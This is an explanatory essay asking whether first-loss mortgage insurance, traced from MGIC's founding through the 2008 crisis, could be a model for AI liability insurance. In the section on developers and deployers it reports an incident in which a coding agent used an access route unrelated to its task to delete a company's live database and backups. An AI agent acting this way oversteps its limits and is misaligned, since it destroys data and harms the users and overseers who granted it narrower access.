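# Partial First-Loss Cover: Can Mortgage Insurance Be a Model for AI Liability Insurance?

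## What would it mean to insure only the first part of an AI loss?

First-loss cover pays from the first dollar of a loss up to a set amount and leaves the policyholder to bear anything above it. US mortgage lenders have bought this kind of cover since 1957, when the Mortgage Guaranty Insurance Corporation (MGIC) founded the private mortgage insurance industry. When a borrower stops paying and the house sells for less than the debt, the mortgage insurer pays the first part of the shortfall and the lender bears the rest. Could an insurer cover an AI company in the same way, paying for the first part of the harm its systems do and leaving the company to pay for the rest?

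Lawsuits over AI already raise the question of who is responsible for these systems and who should pay (EconoFact, *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?*, 2026). Insurance spreads losses that would ruin one firm across many firms, but a firm that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. First-loss cover is attractive because the company would still have a financial reason to prevent serious accidents. The insurer would pay for minor accidents in full, but the company would pay for most of a serious one.

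### One loss, four contracts

Suppose an AI system causes a $100 loss. The company that runs it has paid an insurer a premium, the price of the policy, and their contract sets how they split the loss. The results below show the split under four possible contracts. They also include a $10 loss, because two of the contracts split a $100 loss the same way.

| Contract | $100 loss: insurer pays | $100 loss: insured pays | $10 loss: insurer pays | $10 loss: insured pays |
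|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $100 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Deductible of $20 | $80 | $20 | $0 | $10 |
| Coinsurance, insured's share 20 percent | $80 | $20 | $8 | $2 |
| First-loss cover up to $20 | $20 | $80 | $10 | $0 |

A deductible is the first part of a loss, which the insured pays before the insurer pays anything, such as the few hundred dollars a car owner pays after a minor accident. A limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy. Full cover pays the whole loss here because its limit is at least $100, while the first-loss contract pays only the first $20 because that is its limit. The retained loss is whatever the insured must pay itself under any of these contracts.

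Under coinsurance, insurer and insured each pay a percentage, fixed in advance, of every covered loss. The glossary of Kunreuther (1998), in *Paying the Price*, defines the term this way, and this is the meaning that matters for AI contracts. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* compiled by NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, also lists a second meaning, a clause in property policies that penalizes owners for buying too little cover.

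Mortgage insurance is first-loss cover, in which the insurer pays the lender's loss up to a ceiling set as a percentage of the loan. The actuarial firm Milliman writes in *Calculating the historical benefit of private mortgage insurance* (2026) that the insurer reimburses the lender for "a contractually specified share of losses", which sounds like coinsurance, where the insurer pays a fixed percentage of each loss. But MGIC describes its product as reducing the lender's loss "and, in some instances, eliminating" it. First-loss cover eliminates the lender's loss whenever that loss is within the ceiling, whereas coinsurance would always leave the lender a share. The economists Bhutta and Keys also quote a description of mortgage insurers as standing "in the first loss position on insured mortgages".

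First-loss cover is a deductible turned upside down. With a deductible, the company pays for the scrapes and the insurer pays for the wreck. With first-loss cover the company pays nothing until the loss passes $20, and then it pays every further dollar. In symbols, for a loss of size L:

- a company with a deductible D retains min(L, D), which stops growing once the loss reaches D;
- a company that coinsures at a share c retains cL, which grows with every dollar of loss;
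- a company with first-loss cover up to a limit K retains max(L − K, 0), which is zero until the loss passes K and then grows dollar for dollar.

First-loss cover is an ordinary insurance policy with no deductible and a limit low enough that a serious accident would exceed it. As with other policies that have an annual limit, the policyholder bears any further losses once claims have used up that limit (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*). A company's losses usually exceed its limit because it misjudged the risk or because nobody would sell it more cover, whereas under a first-loss design the parties choose a low limit so that the company still has something to lose.

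That choice is also easy to undo. Insurers sell excess policies, which cover losses above the limit of a basic policy. If a company bought one on top of its first-loss cover, a second insurer would bear the losses that the low limit had left with the company. A contract that relies on the company retaining those losses therefore has to forbid, or at least cap, further cover above the first layer.

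### Moral hazard, adverse selection and the tail

Insurers and others have reason to want the company to bear part of the loss itself because of moral hazard, which means that the insured has less reason to take care once someone else pays for its losses. Suppose a $3 safety test would remove a one-in-ten chance of the $100 loss. The test saves $10 on average, so an uninsured company would run it. A fully insured company would spend $3 and save nothing, because the whole saving would go to the insurer.

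More generally, this test is worth its price to the company only if the company's retained loss would exceed $30, since a tenth of $30 is the $3 that the test costs. In the contracts above, the deductible and the coinsurance both leave the company with $20, so it skips the test. First-loss cover leaves it with $80, so it runs the test. But now take a smaller fault, with an even chance of causing the $10 loss, which a $2 repair would prevent. The company with the deductible expects to lose $5 and makes the repair. The company with first-loss cover expects to lose nothing and leaves the fault alone. (All this supposes that the insurer charges the same premium whether or not the company takes the precaution. An insurer that can observe the precaution can reward it.)

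In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) ties the size of the moral hazard mainly to the policy limit, with greater coverage creating more potential moral hazard. That fits the $100 loss better than the $10 loss, where even a very low limit is enough to remove the company's entire stake. Trout, who works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, lists deductibles and copayments among the tools insurers use to keep their customers exposed to losses. With a deductible, the customer pays the first dollars of every loss, but only those.

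Economists distinguish between an insured company's care, the precautions it takes while doing something risky, and its activity, how much of the risky thing it does. For a driver, care is how cautiously one drives each mile and activity is the number of miles. Moral hazard can affect both. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a mathematical treatment of insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight), gives an example of each. Full cover weakens the provider's investment in safety, which is a matter of care, while insured users may put agents to work where mistakes cost more, which is closer to activity. In the paper's model, a provider with full insurance and no accountability of its own spends as little on safety as it can. These results describe incentives in a model and do not measure how far real companies would go.

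Adverse selection affects who buys insurance, whereas moral hazard affects how they behave once insured. It is the tendency of those with a higher than average chance of loss to seek more insurance than others do. Suppose one AI company has a 5 percent chance of the $100 loss, another has a 20 percent chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. If both buy full cover, the insurer expects to pay an average of $12.50 per company and must charge at least that. The safer company, whose expected loss is only $5, may well decline. The insurer is then left with a customer whose expected loss is $20 and a premium that does not cover it. Trout and colleagues describe how responsible firms correctly judge that a uniform rate overcharges them, and leave.

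The tail consists of rare, very large losses. Air Canada's loss from having to honor a discount its chatbot invented was small, and first-loss cover would have paid such a claim in full. Insurers speak of catastrophic risk from roughly hundreds of millions of dollars upward, and Trout and colleagues consider losses above about $50 billion all but uninsurable for private companies. Every policy with a limit leaves the most extreme losses with the insured. First-loss cover has a lower limit, so it also leaves the insured with large but quite imaginable losses.

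### The insured's own loss and harm to others

Mortgage insurance covers the lender's own loss, which makes it first-party insurance. The lender has already paid out the money, so if the borrower defaults, the lender bears whatever the insurer does not pay. Nobody has to sue the lender or prove that it was careless for this to happen.

Liability insurance pays what a company owes to other people it has harmed, usually along with the cost of defending the claim. The injured people bear the loss first, and it reaches the company only if they can identify the company as responsible, bring a claim, win or settle, and then collect. In 2025, for example, EconoFact reports that a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded more than $240 million to the victims, who had borne the loss until the verdict.

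The difference determines who bears the part of a loss that the insurer doesn't pay. In the earlier example, a first-loss policy pays $20 of a $100 loss. If the loss is a lender's bad loan, the lender bears the other $80. If the loss is an injury to a stranger, the company owes the stranger that $80, but if it has only $30, the stranger goes without the remaining $50. Companies whose assets can't cover the damages they owe are called judgment-proof, and Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, observes that victims or taxpayers then foot the bill. The contract leaves the insured with an $80 retained loss in both cases, but only the lender is certain to bear all of it.

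A lender can reduce its retained loss only by making fewer bad loans or by recovering more from each. A company facing a liability claim can also reduce its retained loss by winning in court, whether or not its system did the harm. Trout finds this pattern in cyber insurance, where insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This lowered the risk of liability but raised the risk of another incident.

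If the contract counts defense costs against the limit, the insurer could spend its entire thin first layer of $20 on lawyers in a hard-fought case before the injured person receives anything. Mortgage insurance doesn't have this problem, because the lender is both the injured party and the policyholder.

### Developers and deployers

"An AI company" can mean a developer or a deployer. A developer trains an AI model and controls its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), its safeguards and its updates. A deployer uses a model in its own product or operations, whether or not it trained the model.

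An accident in April 2026 involved both. PocketOS, an American company whose software manages bookings for car rental firms, was using Anysphere's coding agent, Cursor, which was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 seconds*, which draws largely on PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It found an access route unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, in nine seconds. The volume held the company's live database and its latest backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage, and Railway later recovered the recent data.

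Each company controlled a different part of this. Anthropic, the developer, decided how to train Claude to handle destructive commands and when to release a better version. Anysphere decided what checks Cursor placed between the model and a customer's systems. It was a deployer because it had not trained Claude, although Trout and colleagues call firms that build agents on other companies' models "downstream developers". PocketOS was also a deployer. It chose the tool, assigned the task, wrote the project's safety rules and relied on backups stored in the same volume as the data. Railway, which supplied storage and not AI in this episode, had built a deletion command with no confirmation step. The extent of PocketOS's control is open to dispute. Critics on social media said the company had given the agent too much access, and Crane replied that the agent "found" the access by itself.

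The same nine seconds caused losses that fall under more than one kind of policy. The outage and the work of rebuilding records were PocketOS's own losses. First-loss cover for the first ten hours of downtime would have left the company to bear the other twenty, while a ten-hour deductible would have left it to bear only the first ten. The rental firms' missing reservations were harm to others, which would fall under PocketOS's liability insurance if those firms had a valid claim. A claim by PocketOS against Anysphere, Railway or Anthropic would have gone to those companies' liability insurers.

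A retained loss encourages caution only in the company that bears it. If PocketOS had to bear most of the cost of a long outage, it would have good reason to move its backups and secure its credentials. Anthropic would have reason to change Claude only if PocketOS could make Anthropic pay or take its business elsewhere.

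## How did MGIC's partial cover work?

American companies insured home loans before MGIC, but they guaranteed the whole loan. In the late nineteenth century, New York's title insurers, which protected buyers against defects in the ownership of land, began to guarantee mortgage repayment as well. Browne (1979), in *The Private Mortgage Insurance Industry, The Thrift Industry and the Secondary Mortgage Market*, describes how these mortgage guaranty companies bought loans from lenders, guaranteed the principal and interest, and sold the loans to investors, either singly or as certificates for shares in a pool. The lender had sold the loan and the investor held a guarantee, so neither had much reason to check whether the borrower could pay.

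The guaranty company did have a reason to ask, since it would have to honor the guarantee. But property prices kept rising, and a company that foreclosed (took the house from a borrower who had stopped paying) could usually sell it at a profit. *History of Mortgage Finance With an Emphasis on Mortgage Insurance* (Herzog, 2009) reports that at the end of 1920 the companies had about $60 million of capital and surplus behind $529 million of guarantees. Then prices fell, and in 1933 New York took over forty-seven companies. By Browne's account, they had $184 million behind $1.7 billion of mortgage and real estate securities, or about 11 cents for each dollar.

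George Alger investigated the collapse for New York's governor and reported in October 1934 that bad luck was only part of the cause. Some companies owned banks and pressed them to make questionable loans, which the companies could then guarantee and sell. Most certificates allowed the company to swap the mortgages behind them, and companies replaced sound loans with loans already in default. They moved foreclosed houses into subsidiaries and listed the subsidiaries' stock as an asset, valued at the full amount of the failed mortgage plus costs. When prices began to fall in 1931, they invoked a clause that let them delay repaying principal for eighteen months, but they kept advertising the certificates as sound until the national bank closure of March 1933.

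Alger also thought the companies should have known that a large loss would come from a property slump. Unlike house fires, which mostly happen one at a time, a slump weakens every mortgage in a city at once, so an insurer can't count on good loans to pay for bad ones. He recommended capping the guarantee on each mortgage relative to the property's appraised value, and a company's total guarantees relative to its capital. New York's legislature instead banned the business in 1938.

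### The government insures everything

By then the federal government had taken over mortgage insurance through the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress created in 1934 to insure lenders against default. Borrowers paid a premium of half a percent a year. Mrotek (2008), in *A Brief History of Mortgage Insurance*, lists the FHA's cover as 100 percent, and Herzog says it reimbursed virtually all of a lender's losses after foreclosure.

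Full cover left lenders little reason to check borrowers or houses, but the FHA checked them itself. It set detailed standards, appraised each house and decided on each loan before insuring it. By the end of 1954 it had insured 2.9 million mortgages, of which 9,253 had ended in foreclosure, and had lost about $3 million in total on the houses it had taken over and resold. This record shows that full cover need not lead to heavy losses when the insurer inspects what it insures, although a strong postwar housing market helped.

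Loans with full cover could also do badly. Under a later FHA program, buyers could put down as little as $200, and the agency paid claims on more than 36 percent of the loans made in 1970. The FHA insured lenders fully in both cases, so the lender's share of the loss can't explain the difference. The very small down payments are a likelier cause.

Lenders disliked the FHA for other reasons. Browne reports that they resented its standards as interference and its appraisals for causing delays, often of thirty to forty-five days. The FHA also capped interest rates below market rates, so lenders made up the difference with upfront charges called points.

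### Karl's company

Max Karl, a Milwaukee real estate lawyer frustrated with closing loans under 100 percent government guarantees, proposed a private company that would insure only the top portion of a mortgage. MGIC's *Company Information* records that he raised $250,000 from investors, family and friends, including his barber. Wisconsin licensed MGIC in February 1957, and the company insured four mortgages the next month, according to Rothburd's *MGIC Investment Corp*.

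MGIC answered applications within a day or two and charged about half as much as the FHA. It could answer quickly because it let lenders appraise the houses themselves and then made spot checks, which left much more of the judgment to lenders than the FHA did.

Wisconsin's regulators wrote their rules for mortgage insurers with the 1930s in mind. The Wisconsin Insurance Department's *Order of the Commissioner of Insurance Adopting Rules* (1957) required an insurer to put 30 percent of its earned premiums into a reserve against "adverse economic cycles". The insurer could draw on the reserve only when a year's losses ran well above the losses assumed in setting its premiums. States now require insurers to reserve half of premiums for ten years, according to *Statement of Patrick Sinks* (2017), the congressional testimony of MGIC's chief executive. The Wisconsin order did not limit how much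 of each loan a company could insure, leaving that to the contract.

MGIC's early contracts seem to have varied. Time's *Insurance* (1968) reports that MGIC lost $64,000 in its first year, partly because many of the loans it had insured, especially on apartments and unsold new homes, turned out to be too speculative. More important, in Time's view, MGIC did not yet insist on a clause that let it pay only 20 percent of a claim in cash and leave the lender to take over the foreclosed house. By 1968, all its policies had this clause.

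Time does not explain what MGIC had to do when a policy lacked this clause. In the standard policy Browne describes, the insurer can instead pay the lender the entire debt and take the house. An insurer that always had to do this would bear the whole loss, as the FHA did. If some of MGIC's early policies worked this way, its cover was partial only once it had the 20 percent option.

### From the claim to the loss

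Herzog explains private mortgage insurance with a $100,000 house on which the buyer puts down $7,000 and the insurer covers "the first $13,000 of the loss". This usual summary describes the outcome fairly well, but the percentage in the contract applies to the lender's claim, not its loss.

The claim is everything the borrower owes when the lender files: the unpaid balance, accumulated interest, and foreclosure costs. The loss is the part of the claim that the proceeds from selling the house don't cover. The claim is normally much larger than the loss, because even a house that has fallen in value is worth something.

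*How mortgage insurance works*, a 2025 MGIC brochure for lenders, gives the example of a $400,000 house bought with $40,000 down and a $360,000 loan, with MGIC insuring 25 percent. The brochure's diagram applies that percentage to the loan alone, which gives $90,000 of cover and $270,000 of "lender exposure". The formula in RiskSpan's *Mortgage Insurance and Loss Severity* applies the percentage to the interest and costs as well.

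Suppose, then, that these buyers default early on, still owing $360,000, and that interest and costs add $24,000. The lender's claim is $384,000, and the insurer chooses how to settle it:

- Under the percentage option, the insurer pays 25 percent of the claim, or $96,000, and the lender keeps the house.
- Under the acquisition option, the insurer pays the full $384,000 and takes the house.

MGIC also lists two newer options, "loss on property sale" and "anticipated loss". Judging by their names, they settle the claim based on the actual or expected loss from selling the house, without the insurer having to take it.

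An insurer that wants to keep its costs down will compare $96,000 with what it would lose by buying the house for $384,000 and reselling it. The results below assume that the sale brings in the same amount after selling costs, whoever sells the house.

| House nets | Loss before insurance | Cheaper option for insurer | Insurer bears | Lender bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $340,000 | $44,000 | Acquisition | $44,000 | $0 |
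| $300,000 | $84,000 | Acquisition | $84,000 | $0 |
| $288,000 | $96,000 | Either | $96,000 | $0 |
| $240,000 | $144,000 | Percentage | $96,000 | $48,000 |
| $200,000 | $184,000 | Percentage | $96,000 | $88,000 |

If the house nets $300,000, the insurer takes it and loses $84,000, which is less than the $96,000 it would otherwise pay. That payment would have given the lender a total of $396,000, or $12,000 more than the borrower owed. If the house nets $240,000, taking it would cost the insurer $144,000, so the insurer pays $96,000 instead, and the lender keeps the house and loses $48,000.

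Let C be the claim, p the percentage of cover and H the net proceeds from selling the house. The percentage option costs the insurer pC, and the acquisition option costs it the loss, C − H. An insurer that picks the cheaper option bears min(C − H, pC), and the lender bears the rest, max(C − H − pC, 0). This is first-loss cover with a limit of pC. The insurer's right to choose produces this result, so the contract need not mention a first loss.

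It also means that the lender loses money only if the house nets far less than its original price. With a $384,000 claim, the lender loses nothing until the house nets less than $288,000, which is 28 percent below that price. If foreclosure costs are higher, a smaller drop causes a loss. Herzog puts these costs at 15 percent or more of the loan in many cases, and MGIC's *The best defense* uses 15 percent in a worked example. On a $360,000 loan, costs of 15 percent raise the claim to $414,000 and the insurer's maximum payment to $103,500, so the lender loses money once the house nets less than $310,500, about 22 percent below the original price.

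The lender would lose about $270,000, the "lender exposure" in MGIC's diagram, only if the house were worthless. The lender also can't lose more than it lent plus interest and costs. Damages for harm to other people have no such limit, so an AI company with the same percentage of cover could face a far larger loss and bear a far larger share of it.

Unlike a fixed sum, a limit tied to the claim rises when delay adds to the claim. Suppose the foreclosure drags on and adds another $10,000 in interest and legal fees. If the house nets $300,000, the insurer bears all of the extra cost. If it nets $240,000, the cover has already run out, so the insurer bears only the $2,500 by which its limit rises and the lender bears the other $7,500. A further $10,000 fall in the price of the house would not raise the limit, so the lender would bear all of it.

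The borrower also has a stake in the loan, and Mrotek's diagram of the risk puts the borrower's equity in the first layer and mortgage insurance in the second. MGIC generally insisted on a down payment of at least 10 percent, and Time credits this requirement for a foreclosure rate about half the FHA's. The comparison with the FHA is therefore poor evidence about the effect of the lender's stake, because the borrower's stake differed too.

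### Why 20 percent?

Accounts of MGIC's early years attribute partial cover to its lower cost. Rothburd writes that Karl believed insuring only the top portion gave lenders a cheaper and easier way to finance buyers with small down payments. Rothburd puts that portion at 25 to 30 percent. Time wrote in 1968 that MGIC took "its usual top 20% of the risk", and Browne gives 20 to 25 percent for the industry in 1979. The percentage was evidently a commercial choice that varied within a range.

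Partial cover also let MGIC insure more loans with the same capital. Fannie Mae, a federally chartered company that buys home loans from lenders, later expected an insurer's total liability under its policies to stay within about 25 times its capital and reserves. Under that limit, Karl's $250,000 would have supported $6.25 million of liability. MGIC could have insured $6.25 million of loans in full, or about $31 million of loans at 20 percent cover.

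Savings and loan associations, the local lenders that became MGIC's main customers, also wanted partial cover. In 1958 their trade league had a bill introduced in Congress for a new federal insurer that would cover only the top 20 percent of each loan, and only for the first ten years. Like MGIC, it would have relied on the lender's own appraisal, with spot checks. The Federal Reserve objected to a second agency and wanted the FHA to handle all such insurance. Banking interests then secured amendments that restored the FHA features the league was trying to escape. The league disowned the bill, and it failed. Browne thinks the discussions leading up to the bill still got these lenders used to partial insurance.

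The title of the House Committee on Banking and Currency's *Home Loan Guarantee Plan* (1958) describes the bill as partial insurance for "90% conventional loans", meaning loans for 90 percent of a house's value without government backing. This suggests that the cover may have been set near 20 percent to make up for the smaller down payment. Covering the top fifth of a 90 percent loan leaves the lender exposed to 72 percent of the house's value, somewhat less than the 80 percent if the buyer had put down 20 percent and bought no insurance. This reason is inferred from the arithmetic, and neither Karl nor the league is on record as giving it.

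The accounts of MGIC's founding by Time, MGIC and Rothburd don't say that partial cover was meant to keep lenders careful. Time presents the 20 percent option as protection for MGIC, which had lost money without it. This suggests that the lender's retained loss was a by-product of limiting the insurer's exposure. Karl may still have seen the advantage of keeping lenders careful, since MGIC let them do the appraisals and needed them to do so honestly.

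The argument about incentives is easier to find in later writing. HOFINET's *Mortgage Insurance*, an overview of schemes in many countries, notes that people often see risk-sharing between insurer and lender as a useful deterrent to moral hazard. Even the insurers have not always relied on this argument. After the 2008 crisis, when US regulators were deciding which lenders would have to keep part of the risk on their loans, the insurers' trade association, MICA, argued that mortgage insurance already gave lenders "skin in the game" because insurers hold them accountable for how they make and manage loans. It did not give the uninsured part of the loan as a reason.

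Browne describes how this supervision worked in the 1970s. Before insuring any loans, the insurer examined the lender's finances, its appraisers' qualifications, its existing loans and how it dealt with late payers. A lender that passed received a master policy and could then submit loans one by one. Insurers decided on 60 to 90 percent of them within one business day, relying heavily on the lender's own work. If a lender's results were disappointing, the insurer could review its applications more closely, offer it training or cancel the master policy, though cancellation did not affect loans already insured.

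Competition weakened these checks. An insurer that turned down a loan expected a rival to accept it, so standards drifted toward those of the least demanding company, a habit the industry called "post office box underwriting". Some insurers also kept deposits at the lenders that sent them business, which made it awkward to refuse those lenders' loans. Lenders tended to leave their best loans uninsured and send the insurers the weaker ones, and the lender's retained loss did not prevent this adverse selection.

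### The 1970 charter rule

Until 1970 Fannie Mae could buy only loans that the government had insured. The Emergency Home Finance Act of that year allowed it to buy conventional loans and created a second buyer, Freddie Mac, where Browne worked as a lawyer. The two companies are known as the government-sponsored enterprises, or GSEs. Congress did not want them to take on the whole risk of loans with small down payments, so for any loan above 75 percent of the property's value, a threshold it raised to 80 percent in 1974, it required one of three protections:

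- a private insurer covers the part of the loan above the threshold;
- the lender agrees to buy back or replace the loan if the borrower defaults, an arrangement known as recourse;
- the lender keeps a share, or participation, of at least 10 percent in the loan.

For the $360,000 loan in MGIC's example, the threshold is now $320,000, so the charter requires only $40,000 of cover. The GSEs have asked for more. In 1979 Freddie Mac wanted insurance on everything above 75 percent of the home's value, which would be $60,000 here. Investors now typically require cover of 25 percent of the loan, or $90,000. Sinks gives an industry range of 6 to 35 percent, depending on the down payment, with an average of 25 percent.

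The lender's share of a loss differs greatly under the three protections. If the claim is $384,000 and the house nets $240,000, the loss is $144,000. Under recourse, the lender takes back the loan and bears the full loss. With a 10 percent participation that shares losses proportionally (coinsurance), the lender bears $14,400 and the GSE bears the rest. With 25 percent mortgage insurance, the insurer pays $96,000 and the GSE bears the remaining $48,000. The lender then bears nothing, unless the buyer can show that the lender misdescribed the loan.

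Insurance was by far the most common choice. Freddie Mac did not accept a participation as a substitute for it, and most of the lenders that sold to Freddie Mac could not offer recourse, because federal rules barred insured savings and loans from selling loans with it. Other regulations also favored insurance. From 1971, federally chartered savings and loans could lend up to 95 percent of a house's value, but above 90 percent they had to insure the top part of the loan or set aside an expensive reserve. MGIC insured $2.8 billion of home loans in 1971 and $7.5 billion in 1972.

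When a lender sold an insured loan, the policy did not change, but the new owner received the cover and took on any loss beyond the insurer's share. A savings and loan that insured a mortgage with MGIC in 1957 and kept it bore that excess loss itself. If the same lender sold an insured loan to Freddie Mac in the 1970s, it still chose the borrower and appraised the house, but Freddie Mac bore the excess loss.

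## Did the part left uninsured keep mortgage lenders careful?

Mortgage insurers give two reasons why partial cover should lead to sound loans. The insurer pays first when a loan fails, so it will check the loan before accepting it. The lender pays whatever the insurer doesn't, so it will choose its borrowers with care. MICA stressed the insurer's check and called its members "the second set of eyes" on a loan. In *Credit Risk Retention* (2011), a letter to federal regulators, MGIC also argued that partial cover influences the lender. It wrote that insurance covers only part of the potential loss partly to keep it affordable and partly to give the lender a reason to "properly service the loan", which means collecting payments and dealing with borrowers who fall behind.

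The US housing boom and crash of the 2000s severely tested the insurers' checks, but it was a much weaker test of whether bearing part of the loss kept lenders careful. By then, lenders sold most of the loans they insured, so others bore the losses that the insurance didn't cover.

### Insurers in the housing boom

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Bhutta and Keys, 2018) uses three sets of loan records to follow the insurers through the boom. Lenders' reports to the government cover the vast majority of American home loans. The insurers' own records list applications for insurance from 1993 to 2013, including those they refused. Records from the companies that collect mortgage payments add the borrower's credit score, the size of the down payment and whether the borrower fell behind.

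In 2007 the number of home-purchase loans with private insurance grew by nearly 50 percent, although house prices in most cities had peaked by the middle of 2006. In Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada, where the boom had been strongest and prices were already falling, insurers were writing more than twice as many policies by the end of 2007 as a year earlier. Nationally, insurance on the riskiest loans, those to borrowers with credit scores below 680 and down payments of 5 percent or less, nearly doubled.

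The insurers had good forecasts. PMI Mortgage Insurance Company, one of the eight insurers then in business, published estimates of the chance that house prices in each city would fall within two years. Its 2006 estimate for San Diego was about 60 percent. Bhutta and Keys found that these estimates predicted the later falls well. They also found that insurers expanded more in cities where PMI had put the chance of a fall higher.

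Some of this business came from borrowers who would earlier have avoided mortgage insurance with a piggyback loan, borrowing 80 percent of the price on one mortgage and most or all of the rest on a second. Investors stopped buying these second loans in late 2006. For every ten piggyback loans that disappeared from a neighborhood, insurers wrote nearly three more policies. MGIC's chief executive told investors in early 2007 that the business was "flowing back to our industry" and that prices had not changed.

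Insurers could have charged more for riskier loans, but for a given down payment, premiums barely changed between 1996 and 2008. In March 2006, MGIC charged the same for a standard, fully documented loan whether the borrower's credit score was 620 or 800. Insurers also charged nothing extra in cities where they expected house prices to fall.

The insurers could also have refused the worse loans, but refusals fell from over 10 percent of applications in 1996 to under 3 percent by the mid-2000s. MGIC's 2011 letter says it approved 93 to 95 percent of applications each year from 2001 to 2007. The remaining 5 to 7 percent is higher than the refusal rate of under 3 percent, but it may include applications that lenders withdrew. In 2009, after the losses had arrived, MGIC approved only 74 percent.

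Insurers had largely stopped reviewing individual loans. By 2003 they wrote most new policies through delegated underwriting, in which the lender approves the insurance on the insurer's behalf. From 2000 until January 2007, MGIC also accepted any loan that the GSEs' software approved. More than a quarter of the loans it insured from 2005 to 2007 qualified this way despite falling outside its published standards. A federal commission investigating the crisis summarized the company's view, based on an interview with its general counsel, as "if it is good for them, it is good for us".

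The loans that insurers accepted in 2007 did almost as badly as the worst loans that banks packaged for private investors. Private insurers covered about half of the mid-2007 home-purchase loans on which borrowers later fell seriously behind.

### The insurer's own moral hazard

Bhutta and Keys argue that insurers accepted loans their own industry expected to fail because insurers have a moral hazard too. They collect premiums years before claims come in, and their shareholders can lose no more than the capital in the company, so policyholders bear any losses beyond that.

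In their model, this lowers the price of insurance. Suppose an insurer covers a quarter of $100 million of loans, and there is a one-in-ten chance of a crash that makes every loan worthless. An insurer with $25 million of capital can pay its claims in full, and it breaks even if it collects about $2.8 million in premiums when there is no crash. An insurer with $5 million of capital can lose only $5 million, so it breaks even on about $560,000. The break-even premium for each dollar lent is φ · min(σB, W) / ((1 − φ)B), where φ is the chance of a crash, σ the insured share, B the amount lent and W the insurer's capital. Once capital is below the promised cover, taking more money out of the company lowers its break-even premium further.

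The weaker insurer will win the business unless somebody insists on a stronger one. Borrowers paid the premiums but did not choose the insurer or receive the claim payments. Lenders chose the insurers, typically spreading their loans across six or seven, but a lender that planned to sell the loan cared about price and speed. One industry executive described a goal of answering lenders within two or three minutes. The GSEs would receive most of the claim payments, so they had the best reason to insist on a stronger insurer. But investors assumed that the government would rescue the GSEs, so they put little pressure on them to check that the insurers could pay.

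One other explanation Bhutta and Keys consider is that the GSEs pushed insurers into taking bad loans. About 90 percent of the growth in insurance in 2007 was on loans the GSEs bought, and growth dropped sharply for loans just above $417,000, the largest the GSEs could buy in most of the country. But insurers had also been refusing fewer of the larger loans, and the larger loans they insured in 2007 went bad at about the same rate as the smaller ones. This suggests that the insurers were willing to take the risk without pressure from the GSEs, even though the GSEs' money made most of the growth possible.

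The surge in new policies began about six months before the insurers' share prices collapsed, which counts against the idea that it started because insurers knew they were already ruined and gambled on a recovery. Bhutta and Keys think such a gamble may explain why the surge continued into late 2007. They also found little sign that federal affordable-housing targets or a few powerful lenders were responsible.

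It is harder to rule out that the insurers simply made a mistake. They expected house prices to fall in many cities, but nobody has published how much they expected a fall to cost them. All the large insurers behaved alike, which is consistent with either the shared incentive that Bhutta and Keys describe or a shared belief that the fall would be mild.

### What the insurers paid

In 2008, mortgage insurers' losses were more than twice their premiums. PMI, Republic Mortgage Insurance Company (RMIC) and Triad Guaranty failed and stopped writing new policies. State regulators had them pay 50 to 60 percent of each approved claim in cash and defer the rest. RMIC had paid everything it owed, with interest, by 2014, according to a letter in which MGIC (2026) asks bank regulators to give more credit for mortgage insurance. PMI has raised its cash payments to 83 percent and Triad to 75 percent, so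 some of their policyholders are still owed money.

The surviving insurers rejected 20 to 25 percent of claims in 2008 and 2009, according to Bhutta and Keys. Many of these rejections were rescissions, in which the insurer cancels a policy from its start because the lender misstated or withheld facts, returns the premiums and owes nothing. The federal commission found that by October 2010 the seven largest insurers had rescinded about a quarter of all claims, worth $6 billion.

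Lenders complained that the insurers' standards had been unclear. Bhutta and Keys add that the insurers kept collecting premiums on equally ineligible loans whose borrowers were still paying. An insurer that checks loans only after they default can collect premiums on all its bad loans and cancel the policies only on those that default. MGIC replies that no mortgage guarantee is unconditional and that fraud was widespread. It cites research that found misreporting in about half of the loans packaged for private investors. But most private insurance covered loans that went to the GSEs, so that figure may not apply to the insured loans.

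MGIC's main defense is the industry's payment record. By its calculation, insurers paid more than $62 billion from 2008 to 2014, or 96 percent of approved claims, and that share had reached 97 percent by the end of 2025. These percentages exclude the claims that insurers rescinded. If lenders file 100 equal claims, and insurers reject 25 and pay 96 percent of what they owe on the rest, the lenders receive the equivalent of 72 claims paid in full.

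Milliman's 2026 study, which the insurers' current trade association commissioned, instead compares the payments the GSEs received with the cover due to them on failed loans. For loans made from 2005 to 2009, the payments came to 97 percent of that cover. This is surprisingly high if insurers rejected a fifth or more of their claims, because rejections should lower the figure. One possible reason is that when an insurer rescinded a policy, the GSE would make the lender buy the loan back. The loss would then move from the GSE to the lender, and the 97 percent would not include it.

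The same study measured how much the GSEs lost on loans of different sizes relative to the value of the house. MGIC's letter reproduces these results for loans made from 2005 to 2009:

| Loan as a share of house value | Loans that failed | Loss on failed loans before insurance | Loss on failed loans after insurance | Loss per $100 lent, after insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80 percent, uninsured | 3.2% | 52% | 52% | $1.70 |
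| 80–90 percent, insured | 8.2% | 57% | 37% | $3.00 |
| 90–100 percent, insured | 10.8% | 57% | 29% | $3.10 |

MGIC emphasizes the fourth column, which shows that the GSEs lost a smaller share of their money on failed insured loans than on failed uninsured ones, even though the uninsured borrowers had made larger down payments. But insured loans failed about three times as often, so for each dollar lent, the GSEs lost almost twice as much on insured loans as on uninsured ones, after the insurers had paid.

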